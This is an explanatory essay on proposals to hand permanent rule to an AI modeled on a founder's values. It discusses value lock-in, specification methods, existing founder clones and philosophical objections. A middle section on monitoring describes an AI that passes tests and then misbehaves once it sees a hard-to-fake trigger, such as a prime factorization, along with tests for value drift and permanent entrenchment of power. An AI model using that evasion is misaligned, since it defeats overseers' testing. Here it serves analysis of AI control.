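# Handing permanent rule to a fixed AI modeled on a founder's values

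## What the proposal is and how a founder could be modeled

A fixed successor is an AI that takes over a particular person's power and then pursues that person's values indefinitely, without ever revising them. That person, called the founder, might rule a state or control a company. The proposal is meant to address an old problem, which is that rulers die and the people who follow them often want different things. Nobody has built such a successor. The idea is part of a wider discussion about what could happen to political power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

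It is unclear how much that difficulty matters in practice. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites two findings that seem to conflict. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Both can be true, because dictators mostly seem to lose power for reasons other than old age, but in a regime that survives its coups and wars, doctrine changes when a new leader takes over. Only a ruler secure enough to worry about what comes afterwards has a use for a fixed successor.

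Medicine might one day stop aging, which would let a founder keep power instead of handing it over. But the founder's values could still change, as people's values do with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. A founder who cares about what they want today therefore has some reason to distrust the person they will be at 150, much as they might distrust an heir. An AI seems to remove both worries, since it need not die and its makers could try to build it so that its goals stay fixed.

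### Drift and lock-in

Value drift is a change in an agent's final goals that its earlier self would reject. Changes in beliefs or methods do not count. A president who wants nobody to go hungry, and who drops price controls after seeing them empty the shops, still has the same goal. If the same president later stops caring whether people go hungry, that is drift. A change the earlier self hoped for, such as becoming less prejudiced, is not drift. A fixed successor may keep learning about economics or weapons, as long as its final goals stay as the founder set them.

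Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the future, such as the values of whoever rules, has become very unlikely to change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord refers to key aspects of a civilization's future that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change, and it is hard to say whether an entity built to dislike a change is able to make it. A fixed successor could have full technical control over its own goals and still never change them. They therefore define lock-in by probability: many outcomes remain open before some moment, and only a much smaller set has any real chance afterwards.

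They admit that their definition does not distinguish a ruler who rashly freezes this year's opinions from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen. Much of the dispute over fixed successors is about that difference. Their central claim is about feasibility, not likelihood. They think AGI-based institutions could hold to a chosen set of values for millions of years, but they allow that almost nobody may want to build one whose goal its builders could not later change.

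### Four ways to carry values into an AI

The specification is whatever carries the founder's values into the machine. The most direct way to make one is to state the values in words or in mathematics. A statement in words, such as a constitution or a testament, is the easiest to produce. Copyists can preserve its sentences exactly, but it omits nearly everything the author would have added if a reader had been able to ask. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers did not record their views in enough detail for anyone now to determine what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create.

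A founder can try to remove the ambiguity by putting the same statement into mathematics, as a goal function, which is a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. If action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), and U(o) is the score of that outcome, the AI picks the action with the highest expected score:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

U represents all of the founder's values, and P represents the AI's beliefs. This division is attractive because P can improve without limit while U stays the same. The drawback is that U covers only the quantities somebody chose to measure. If U depends only on the number of inhabitants alive and their average income, two futures with the same figures get the same score, even if everyone in one of them is in prison.

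A founder can leave a record from which a model infers their values, instead of stating those values directly. A digital twin is a language model given extensive data about one person so that it answers as that person would. For a ruler, the data might include speeches, letters, minutes and recorded decisions. The model can pick up regularities the founder never put into words, including habits the founder would deny. It has no direct evidence about choices the founder never faced, and little about reasons the founder kept private. Rulers also speak for an audience, often in words somebody else wrote. Researchers have begun to measure how accurately digital twins predict the people they are modeled on.

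A more ambitious method is to interview the founder instead of relying on the record. Finnveden and colleagues describe newly designed AGI minds that would spend a long time learning a concept and asking the people who care about it how it should apply in a wide variety of edge cases. Such a mind could also store a huge amount of data about those people and use it later to predict what they would have thought. With a single founder, it could pose a hard case, propose a principle based on the answer, and let the founder object. It would then learn the purpose behind a rule as well as the rule. But the founder's answers would be about imagined cases, and people do not always act as they predict. The interview would also miss questions that neither of them thought to raise, and after the founder's death the AI would answer those from its own understanding.

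The fullest specification would be a whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and answer as that person would. In principle, it would preserve everything that affects the founder's judgment, including doubts and changes of mood, along with anything the founder might prefer to leave out. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of one brain could come into conflict, since each would pursue its own happiness, and that emulations would change over time as humans do. The institution would therefore keep the emulation in storage and start it from its original state whenever it needed a ruling. That emulation would lack the experiences the founder would have gone on to have. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AGI to arrive before emulations do, so a founder who did not want to wait would have to use one of the other methods.

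### What exactly stays fixed

"Never changing" can mean at least three things, and a founder who asks for it may not notice which one they are getting.

The engineers might freeze the whole system, including its beliefs. Every consultation would then start from the same state, and the system's only information about events after the freeze would come from a briefing. This would prevent gradual drift between consultations, but it would also give considerable power to whoever writes the briefing because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, different summaries of the same complex situation could lead to different judgments.

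They might instead freeze the goals and let the beliefs change. This is what "fixed successor" ordinarily means, and it is more useful, because a ruler who cannot learn will not rule competently for long. It is also harder to guarantee. Error-correcting storage can keep a goal's data intact for an extremely long time, but it doesn't prevent changes that arise when a system correctly processes new information. Whether an AI's goals can be kept separate from the rest of its thinking is an open technical question.

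A founder might instead freeze only the procedure for interpreting the goals. The standing instruction could be to start up the stored emulation, put the case to it and obey the answer, or it could be to hold a vote. The rulings may then change a lot over the centuries while the method stays the same. Finnveden and colleagues think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A founder who accepted that would bind the future to a method but give up control over its results.

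Choosing a specification still leaves the choice among these open. A written text can stay unchanged while the AI learns and comes to interpret it differently.

### The systems that exist

Companies have so far built much more modest systems. Panasonic has gone furthest in modeling a founder after his death. Its founder, Konosuke Matsushita, died in 1989. In 1932, according to Panasonic's *Group CEO Message*, he set out a 250-year plan in ten phases of 25 years. In November 2024 the company announced an AI clone of him based on his writings, his speeches and more than 3,000 voice recordings. The Japan Times reported that Panasonic made the clone because fewer and fewer people remained whom Matsushita had trained in person, and that it wanted the clone to eventually help make business decisions. Early demonstrations were less demanding. Fortune's *Japan's 'god of management' has come back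 as an AI avatar* (2024) recounts that the clone was asked whether living well means living long, a question with very few wrong answers, and replied that the secret is to remember the spirit of youth.

*Development of the "Konosuke Matsushita" Re-creation AI System*, by its developers Onishi, Takagishi and colleagues (2025, in Japanese), explains how the system composes a reply. The developers took Matsushita's collected statements, put old-fashioned wording into standard modern Japanese, removed statements that repeated one another in meaning, and paired each remaining statement with an invented question that it could answer. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves ten passages from this database, and a language model writes a reply from them. The developers' instructions to the model also described the times in which Matsushita spoke, such as the Great Depression and the postwar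 recovery, and gave priority to statements about ideas they considered central, among them respect for people. How often Matsushita repeated an idea is evidence of how much he cared about it, so removing duplicates loses some of that evidence.

Eight specialists who study Matsushita or learned from him scored the system over three rounds. On a scale of one to five, its score for likeness rose from 3.06 to 4.45, and its score for historical accuracy rose from 2.70 to 3.90. Likeness meant that a reply contained his characteristic phrases. The criteria did not cover whether he would have made the same decision as the system.

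One example in the paper is more informative than the scores. When the developers asked what matters most in management, the early version answered enthusiasm and the improved version answered respect for people, one of the themes the new instructions favored. Matsushita may well have said both at different times. The developers' choice of emphasis probably put one above the other, and a founder would especially want a successor to get that ranking right.

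Panasonic has since described the system more cautiously, explaining in a footnote to *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026) that the AI conveys Matsushita's management philosophy and is "not intended to replicate or represent" him. On that description, executives can consult it as they would a book of his sayings, but they can't reasonably count its answer as the founder's vote.

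Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his podcast interviews, public writing and a body of internal communications, at first to help him draft text. He then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can talk a matter through with the "Jeremy Allaire skill" before bringing it to him, according to Sarah Kessler's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (The Straits Times, 2026). Because Allaire is alive, he can contradict the agent. Mark Zuckerberg has been training a similar character at Meta on his mannerisms, public statements and recent thinking about strategy. *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that it was at an early stage in April 2026.

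The nearest case in government is a language model that an institute under China's internet regulator presented in May 2024. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reported that the model was trained on seven databases, one of which held Xi Jinping Thought, the sitting president's doctrine. The model was still in internal testing at the time.

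All of these systems advise or speak, but none of them rules. Some people do plan to give an AI authority, but there has been no sign that any such AI is modeled on a founder. For example, the startup Skyfall intends to buy a company and give an AI real power over it, with the goal of doubling its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). A fixed successor would need both to be modeled on the founder and to have the authority to rule.

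### An invented case

A founder might leave a fixed AI successor one rule, to protect the people of the nation. When the founder writes it, every person in the country has one body, is born once and dies once. The founder has lived through a war and a famine, and the people around the founder understand the rule in roughly the same way.

Two hundred years later, most of the inhabitants are digital minds, which run on computers. Any digital mind can copy itself in an afternoon, and the copy remembers the same childhood. Some keep backups, and some run on machines abroad. A minority of the inhabitants still have bodies and need farmland and hospitals, while the digital minds need electricity.

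The successor has to decide whom the rule covers, including whether a million copies of one inhabitant outweigh a city of half a million people with bodies, and whether deleting an hour-old copy kills a person. A written text still contains only the same six words. A model trained on the founder's speeches has plenty of material on borders and grain but none on backups. An interviewer might have asked the founder about copies, if it had thought to. An emulation would have to learn two centuries of history before it understood the question, and doing so might slightly change its values.

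The successor might decide that every copy of a person counts, and move electricity from the hospitals to the computers. The founder might have done the same, or might have been appalled. That is a question of fidelity, meaning how closely the successor's judgments match those the founder would have made. But there may be no judgment to match, because the founder's values may never have settled what a person is once people can be copied. It is then hard to say what the successor bases its decisions on in new cases. Authorship is a separate question. Even if the founder would have agreed with the decision, the founder is long dead, and a patient in a hospital that lost power could fairly ask whose decision it was.

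## The view that a fixed AI would preserve the founder's values

A founder might argue that better engineering would solve the problems raised by the hospital and the million copies. If the successor could consult a full record of the founder's mind, and permanently loyal machines could carry out its answers, the founder's values would govern new cases as well as old ones. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed argument that people could build such a system. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies how AGI might change the world.

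These writers mostly regard such a successor as a danger. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill thinks that people likely to become global dictators are more prone than others to sadism and narcissism. But the methods these writers describe would preserve cruel values as well as kind ones, so a founder could still use them.

### What the argument claims

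Finnveden and colleagues claim that lasting lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Even for this weaker claim, they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. A founder who controls one company or one medium-sized country doesn't meet that condition.

In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the computer engineer Wei Dai questioned whether feasibility is the right question. Dai wrote that if the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility. Dai then conceded that this criticism might be unfair, since some readers doubt that lock-in is feasible at all. Still, a founder should care how much value is lost, because a successor that preserves the founder's goals by giving up most of what the founder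 wanted to achieve would serve the founder poorly.

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future might turn out to be will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. But most of the ways this could happen don't involve one person's stored values. For example, settlers might divide up the stars, or one country might come to dominate the others. So even if MacAskill is right, his estimate is little evidence of how faithful an AI copy of a founder's values would be.

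*What We Owe the Future* lists three ways for people to project their values into the future: make AI agents whose goals closely match their own, write a goal directly into an AI, or upload themselves. Much of its argument rests on software not aging and the fact that it can be copied exactly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that firms and computer programs can also outlive people, yet their values still change.

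In the later essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate his personality very closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. The example works better with the AGI than with the upload, because uploaded copies of Stalin might have turned on one another.

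### Why AI might be more loyal than people

Human officials have goals of their own, such as survival and status, and usually need to believe something that justifies their orders. A monarchy, for instance, may be more stable if its subjects hold religious beliefs that support the monarch. Human regimes therefore have a reason to adjust their doctrine to what their supporters will accept. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI could share the institution's goal, so nobody would need to win it over.

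This view assumes that engineers can give an AI the goal they intend. How to do so is known as the alignment problem, and Finnveden and colleagues say it is unsolved. But they argue that solving an easier version of it would be enough for a founder. The AI only needs to be about as capable as a human. It can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant ruler could forbid rivals from using faster AI that nobody has aligned. And its values don't have to match the founder's exactly, as long as they are close enough.

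The second of those concessions depends on the founder already being dominant, because a founder with competitors would be under pressure to use the more capable system before anyone had finished checking it. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. They expect misaligned AI would then probably end up in control, in which case a founder's values would survive only by luck.

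### Keeping the record intact

A stored mind could answer questions about a new dilemma, unlike the people who wrote the Bible. The first task is to stop it from decaying.

A computer stores a mind as a very long string of ones and zeros, called bits, and now and then a fault or a cosmic ray flips one. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and go with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that an error in one copy makes an error in another no more likely. With p = 0.01, the chance that at least two copies out of three are wrong is

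3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. With five copies, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time. The error rate falls by a factor of roughly 30 with each extra pair of copies, so a small amount of extra hardware goes a long way. The same trick works for calculations: several machines carry out each step, and the most common result goes into the next one.

Real hardware is far more reliable than 99%. In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden answered a reader who asked how much storage it would take to keep data safe for a billion years. Finnveden assumed that each bit has about a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day, and that the computer resets every copy to the majority value once a day. With one copy, a bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three, almost every bit survives, but a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would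 still pick up roughly a million errors. With five, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

An earthquake that destroyed the building would destroy all five copies, so Finnveden added backups at five sites, which brings the total to 25 times the original storage. Storing all of a civilization's data this way would be a heavy burden, but storing a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, would take few resources. The calculation also depends on somebody keeping the power on and replacing worn-out drives for a billion years.

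Voting works well for stored data because the copies fail independently and somebody recorded the correct value of each bit at the start. It works much less well for judgments. Three copies of the founder's mind have the same memories and blind spots, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Suppose that half of the 1% error rate comes from mistakes that every copy makes together. The majority of three is then wrong slightly more than 0.5% of the time, and the majority of a thousand would still be wrong 0.5% of the time. Nobody can check the vote against an original answer either, because the founder never recorded a view on questions such as whether deleting a backup kills somebody.

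Dai gave an example of how this could go wrong. A civilization has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument is mistaken, but all of the civilization's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it. They approve the design and start producing something other than pleasure, even though the stored goal is unchanged and all its copies still match.

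### Restarting the judge

Finnveden writes in the same discussion that if an AI's goals were stored in a file separate from everything it learned, a founder could preserve them by doing little more than keeping redundant copies of that file. Finnveden adds that *AGI and Lock-in* mostly assumes a harder case, in which AGI stores its values as humans seem to, across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. Any new experience might then shift those values a little.

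As a remedy, Finnveden and colleagues propose using the stored mind as a judge, restarted from its original state for each hard case. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a similar arrangement for a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. Its engineers would give an AGI the goal of enforcing the constitution and the power to do so, and would store copies of it in several places. They would periodically reload the original to check on later versions that had gone on learning. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

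But an AI modeled on Madison would need to be told what a computer is, and whoever told it could sway its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. In the electricity case, one copy might read about the patients first and another about the digital minds. The copies could also advise on how to brief further copies, and then discuss the decision or vote on it.

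Voting cancels out chance differences between the copies, while discussion can bring up a fact that was missing from one of the briefings. But discussion also lets one persuasive copy lead the others into the same mistake. The institution could have the copies vote before and after they talk, and look closely at any case where many of them switched sides. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their procedure would leave some arbitrariness, but they think it could remove a lot.

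They also warn that repeated resets would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human. An emulation of the founder would repeatedly wake up in an unfamiliar century, answer a question, and lose all memory of it. A founder might agree to this in advance but feel differently on waking.

### The systems that carry out the rulings

A judge activated only for hard cases can't run a power grid or command an army. Other AI systems would do that work, and they would have to keep learning to do it well. The institution could give each one a full understanding of the founder's values and check it for drift. Finnveden and colleagues tentatively prefer to have the working systems aim instead at whatever the judge would want, and ask it when they are unsure.

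An AI that defers to the judge is easier to check than one that applies its own version of the founder's values. The AI that manages the grid doesn't need a correct theory of what a person is. It needs to predict the judge's decisions fairly well and be motivated to follow them. Supervisors can test its predictions by asking the judge, and they can test its motivation separately. When a million copies of one inhabitant ask for electricity, the AI should recognize that the case is unusual and send it to the judge. The arrangement also prevents different parts of the government from developing slightly different versions of the founder's values and fighting over them.

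One bad ruling by the AI would spread everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several judges settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. But if the judges are all copies of the same founder, they may all make the same mistake.

The institution would return working systems to a tested state as often as it could. The grid manager might be reset every night. An AI engineer that needs months to design a reactor could not be reset that often, so copies with less exposure to the project would have to approve each new design. These supervisors might not know whether every choice was the best one, but they could block anything catastrophic. The institution would also keep retesting its systems in simulated emergencies, including ones that gave them a chance to betray it.

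An AI that planned to pass such tests and misbehave later would look for some sign that it was no longer being tested. The testers would normally be at least as capable as the AI, so they could notice and remove most of these signs. But some signs are hard to fake. It can be practically impossible to find the two prime factors of a very large number, but easy to check them by multiplying. An AI could behave well until somebody showed it the factors of one particular number, and testers who couldn't find those factors couldn't test what it would do after seeing them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever it receives an input of this kind, and examining its internal computations for signs of what it intends. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

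The successor would also have to stay in power. Soldiers and security forces often bring down a government by launching a coup or by standing aside while others do, and loyal AI forces would remove that danger. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution might keep power with fairly limited surveillance, as long as it stopped other people from acquiring very destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack could do more damage if power were centralized.

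The founder wouldn't need all of this on the first day. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to become secure for another 20, and then use those 20 years to gain 40 more. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar gradual process, in which a group can put off deciding exactly which values to lock in. This delay suits an undecided group better than a founder who fears changing their own mind, because the founder and their human staff could still alter the specification during those decades.

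### Telling drift from learning

When the judge learns something new and makes a surprising decision, it may have applied its old values correctly to new facts, or its values may have changed. Finnveden and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that the values have changed, and each suggests a test.

The clearest evidence that the judge has drifted is a decision that contradicts one of the founder's stated values so plainly that any sensible listener would see the conflict. For example, a founder who wrote that the state must never let a patient die to save electricity left little room for interpretation.

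The second test uses a less-informed version of the judge. The institution gives it a short, faithful summary of what the better-informed version wants to do, or how it reached that view. If the less-informed version is confident that the plan breaks a rule it never wanted anyone to break, that counts as evidence of drift. Other AI systems could search for summaries that would provoke this reaction, or the less-informed version could question the better-informed one directly.

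Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this test is hard to set up fairly, because a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. For example, "The judge cut the power to a hospital" might leave out that the hospital was empty. They suggest either strictly defining what makes a summary faithful or requiring the less-informed version to be very sure before it objects. A strict test would often prevent the judge from acting on what it had learned, while a lenient one might miss slow drift.

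In the third test, the institution checks whether the decision depends on something that should not matter. For example, if copies side with the patients when they hear about the hospitals first, but with the digital minds when they hear about those first, the order of the briefing is determining the decision. The copies themselves judge which influences should be irrelevant. This is sensible, since an outsider's view might differ from the founder's, but it means the test will miss any bias the copies don't recognize as one.

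These tests would probably catch many sudden or erratic changes. They would be much worse at catching a mistake that every copy makes regardless of the order in which it receives the evidence, and that contradicts nothing the founder wrote. The civilization in Dai's example could pass all three tests. The tests also compare the judge with earlier versions of itself, so if the original model of the founder was wrong about the value of a patient's life, they would help preserve that error.

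### Avoiding dangerous ideas

Sometimes the tests would keep showing drift, or the copies would never agree. An institution that feared drift enough could then stop thinking about the question. If it had to make a decision, it could choose an option that was not the best but clearly not disastrous, such as leaving the electricity supply as it was. It could also design simple AI systems to recognize the argument that had caused the trouble and keep it away from the other systems.

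Finnveden and colleagues argue that the institution could avoid philosophical questions it didn't need to answer and, with enough power, stop everyone else from investigating them too. Incoherent values could last indefinitely if nobody was allowed to examine them. In the extreme case they describe, the institution could halt technological and social change so that it never faced a dilemma its founders hadn't already considered.

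Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably caught every argument exploiting a flaw in the AIs' reasoning. Dai also said that technological progress often raises philosophical questions, including how to use a new technology safely, so it may be hard to stop philosophical progress while technological progress continues. Finnveden replied that an unreasonably conservative institution could do this by giving most AIs narrow jobs, having a few work on engineering, and letting none do anything resembling ethics. Finnveden added that this seemed like a bad idea.

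Handing permanent rule to a fixed AI would often be a bad idea from the founder's point of view as well. A founder who wanted the nation to become richer or settle other planets would have to give up those goals to keep the others fixed. Some founders also want to hear good arguments against their own opinions, and an AI that never considered new arguments would fail to preserve that value from the start. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that some values can't be locked in, because they oppose being locked in or require a way of making decisions that can't stay stable for long.

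Finnveden and colleagues think institutions that keep investigating philosophy might all eventually behave in much the same way, whatever values they started with, for instance if there are moral truths for them to discover. In that case, a founder probably couldn't have a successor that both thinks freely and keeps the founder's particular values.

### How long it could last

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing information and preventing outside disruption are solid, but they are less sure that engineers can align an AI and keep it aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

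They are especially confident that a civilization could stay stable for millions of years if it stayed on Earth, because it could stagnate completely and still survive. Over trillions of years it would have to leave Earth, which takes more technology than exists today, and it might encounter unexpected physical events or alien civilizations. They think aliens are the most likely of these to disrupt its stability. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly well supported.

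The greater confidence about stability over millions of years therefore comes partly from the option of stopping almost everything. That confidence doesn't fully apply to a successor that keeps learning and governs a changing society, which most founders would probably want. The estimates also cover only whether the values stay the same once they are in place, not how accurately they match the founder's.

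### One imperfect handover or many

Finnveden and colleagues argue that the AI doesn't have to copy the founder's values perfectly, as long as it serves them better in the long run than human heirs would. An AI that mostly shares a group's values and never has to hand over power again might do better than many generations of humans, who would lose some of those values at every handover.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI keeps 70% of the founder's values and never changes, while each human heir keeps 95% of the previous ruler's values. After n handovers, the heirs retain 0.95ⁿ of the founder's values, which is 95% after the first handover, 73.5% after the sixth and 69.8% after the seventh, when they first fall below the AI's 70%. After the twentieth, they retain 36%. If each reign lasts 25 years, the seventh handover comes 150 years after the founder's death.

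The result depends heavily on the numbers. If each heir keeps 99% of the previous ruler's values, the AI doesn't overtake the heirs until the thirty-sixth handover. The result also depends on what the founder wants to maximize. A founder who cares equally about every reign should compare totals across reigns, and under the original numbers the heirs' early lead keeps their total higher until the fourteenth reign. A founder who mainly wants to protect living friends and grandchildren should probably choose the heirs.

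The calculation also assumes that losses compound, because each heir starts from the previous ruler's values. But if each heir instead studies the founder's own writings and recovers 95% of the original values, the twentieth heir is as close to the founder as the first, and the AI never becomes closer than the heirs. Changes can also cancel out, as when a harsh ruler follows a lenient one. MacAskill observes that the liberal values in the US Constitution have survived in a modified but recognizable form for more than two centuries, under a long series of leaders who disagreed with one another. However, a steady 5% loss leaves out the risk that a single heir could reject the founder's values completely.

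The AI's 70% rate of agreement with the founder might also fall, even if its goals never change. That figure would come from cases people could test while the founder was alive, and the AI's judgments might match the founder's less often in a world of digital minds. Heirs would face the same unfamiliar cases, but they could notice that a policy was going badly and change course for reasons the founder would have accepted. The fixed AI could change its methods, but it could not correct a mistake in its goals.

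A larger difficulty is that a person's values don't lie on a single scale. One AI might keep 70% of them and lose the founder's taste in architecture, dislike of gambling and other minor preferences. Another might keep the founder's commitment to order, prosperity and national strength, and lose the founder's reluctance to kill people who stand in the way. Both could get the same score, but the second would horrify the founder. That reluctance may affect only a few decisions, so it would count for little in an average.

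Finnveden and colleagues illustrate "close enough" with a system that prevents the use of weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't have to settle every borderline case as its makers would have, provided that it stops all the flagrant ones and rarely interferes with ordinary life. That standard is reasonable for a ban on a few weapons, but a successor that rules a whole country would face borderline cases all the time. Before accepting a 70% copy of their values, the founder would need to know what was in the other 30%.

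## The view that a fixed copy becomes a caricature

Some critics think that freezing a person's values changes those values. They would expect the successor to misrepresent the founder even if engineers raised the 70% to 100%, so that on the day of the handover it gave the founder's own answer to every question anyone could think to ask. On this view, the successor would be a caricature that keeps or exaggerates the founder's most typical traits and loses the exceptions, doubts and openness to reasons.

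The case rests partly on philosophical accounts of what it is to value something and partly on Plato's objections to ruling by written law. If these arguments work, a successor could stay exactly as its makers left it and still be unfaithful. Robin Hanson and the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller object instead that a complex system in power will change.

### Valuing as a capacity

In *The Afterlife* (2012), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler describes valuing as a bundle of attitudes and dispositions, restating an account from his earlier essay "Valuing". Someone who values a thing believes it is valuable. They are prone to various emotions about it, depending on how it fares, and they feel that those emotions are deserved. They also tend to treat certain facts about it as reasons to act.

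A founder might value the national language in this way. The founder thinks it worth keeping, is proud when a novel finds readers abroad, grieves when the last speaker of a dialect dies, and sees a reason to act when a school closes in a border town. Over thirty years in power, the founder pays for schools, bans foreign shop signs and commissions a dictionary. An AI could reproduce all of those decisions. But then a young poet starts mixing the language with one that immigrants speak. The founder might have thought the poems damaged the language or renewed it, and would probably have had to read them to find out.

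In the record, the founder always sided against foreign words. But in the founder's time, those words may have come with an occupying army, and the founder may never have encountered a harmless one. An AI that generalized from the record would mistake the founder's circumstances for the founder's character, and it would probably ban the poems.

Scheffler told Richard Marshall, in the interview *Death, Afterlife, Justice and Value*, that this account rules out treating valuing as simply a kind of desiring or believing. This is a difficulty for the simpler specifications, because a goal function represents values as something like desires of different strengths, and a testament mostly records beliefs about what is good.

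A person may not even need to believe that something is valuable in order to value it. Robbie Kubala's *Valuing and Believing Valuable* (2017) describes a man, Rafael, who thinks that watching professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup, he starts watching the matches in pubs. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final and isn't ashamed of caring, but when asked, he still says that following football isn't a worthy pursuit. He may value only the excitement of the tournament, but if he keeps watching after it ends, Kubala thinks he probably values football itself.

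People also believe that many things are valuable without caring much about them. If a founder praises opera in every speech but cancels cabinet meetings for football, a successor modeled on the speeches could end up building opera houses. Kubala means this as a correction to Scheffler, but it also strengthens the case against written specifications. If valuing something doesn't require believing it is valuable, what remains is emotions and habits of deliberation, which are harder to write down than beliefs.

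Scheffler doesn't think it foolish to want one's values to last. He sees almost a conceptual link between valuing something and wanting it preserved, and he thinks wills matter to people because they offer, or seem to offer, a way of acting after death. But wanting a language to flourish is different from wanting one's own attitude to it to rule forever. The two could conflict if, for instance, strict rules about foreign words drove young people to speak another language. Scheffler thinks people often try to preserve their values by joining traditions, which are practices meant to sustain what people value beyond any one lifetime. The people who inherit a tradition can value things for themselves, so they inherit more than a list of decisions.

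In the interview, Scheffler also says that much of the pressure to form values comes from knowing that life is short, and that there is no reason to think the same things would matter to immortal people. This is speculation, and Scheffler admits to having little idea what would matter to them. Still, a successor that never had to choose what to do with a limited life would lack one influence on the founder's priorities.

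### Traditions as arguments

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that disagreement is part of what keeps a tradition alive. As Brad Kallenberg explains in *The Master Argument of MacIntyre's After Virtue*, MacIntyre defines a tradition as "an historically extended, socially embodied argument", which is partly about which goods the tradition exists to pursue. MacIntyre applies this to institutions in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*. The common life of a hospital, for example, is partly a continuous argument about what good medicine is. Conservative theorists, following Edmund Burke, had contrasted the stability of tradition with conflict. MacIntyre replies that a tradition that fits this description is "dying or dead".

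Medicine shows that such an argument can change a practice's purpose as well as its methods. Kallenberg points out that doctors once sincerely treated fevers with leeches. Later doctors gave up leeches, a change of method that any AI with the goal of curing fevers could also have made. But doctors have also come to think that good care takes in the whole patient, including their state of mind and social circumstances. That changed what medicine is for, and it came out of earlier doctors' efforts to do their work well. An AI with the fixed goal of curing disease could learn that lonely patients recover more slowly, but it could not come to care about their loneliness for its own sake.

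The earlier doctors might have welcomed that change if they had lived to follow the argument. Other changes in MacIntyre's history would have appalled earlier generations. In Homer's world, virtue meant being good at one's role, and the head of a clan needed courage and fidelity above all. The Athenians kept the word but applied it to human life in general, and Kallenberg writes that none of them could conceive of living like Achilles. A Homeric chief who had wanted his values to govern Athens would have said that the tradition had lost them. A founder can therefore accept all of MacIntyre's account of healthy traditions and reply that the successor is meant to prevent such a tradition.

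Whether that reply works depends on how settled the founder's values are. On MacIntyre's account, nobody's values are entirely settled, because a good life is a search in which people learn more about what they are looking for. Freezing the founder's values would stop that search on the day of the handover. This account seems too strong for some commitments. A founder who has decided never to permit torture doesn't become more faithful to that decision by hearing each new argument for torture. The account is more plausible for the founder's love of the language or ideas about what a good school is like.

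*Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* reads MacIntyre as saying that these arguments happen mostly through people working in conflicting ways, and adds that groups become more rigid once they try to codify what they had understood only implicitly. The evidence for the added point is one blogger's experience of companies. But if it's right, interviewing a founder about a thousand edge cases could make the founder more rigid, and the engineers would then record that more rigid version.

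The best reply to all this is that a stored mind, unlike a text, can respond to reasons. An emulation of the founder could read the poems and be moved by them. Scheffler's account therefore counts heavily against testaments and goal functions and much less against emulations, with digital twins somewhere in between.

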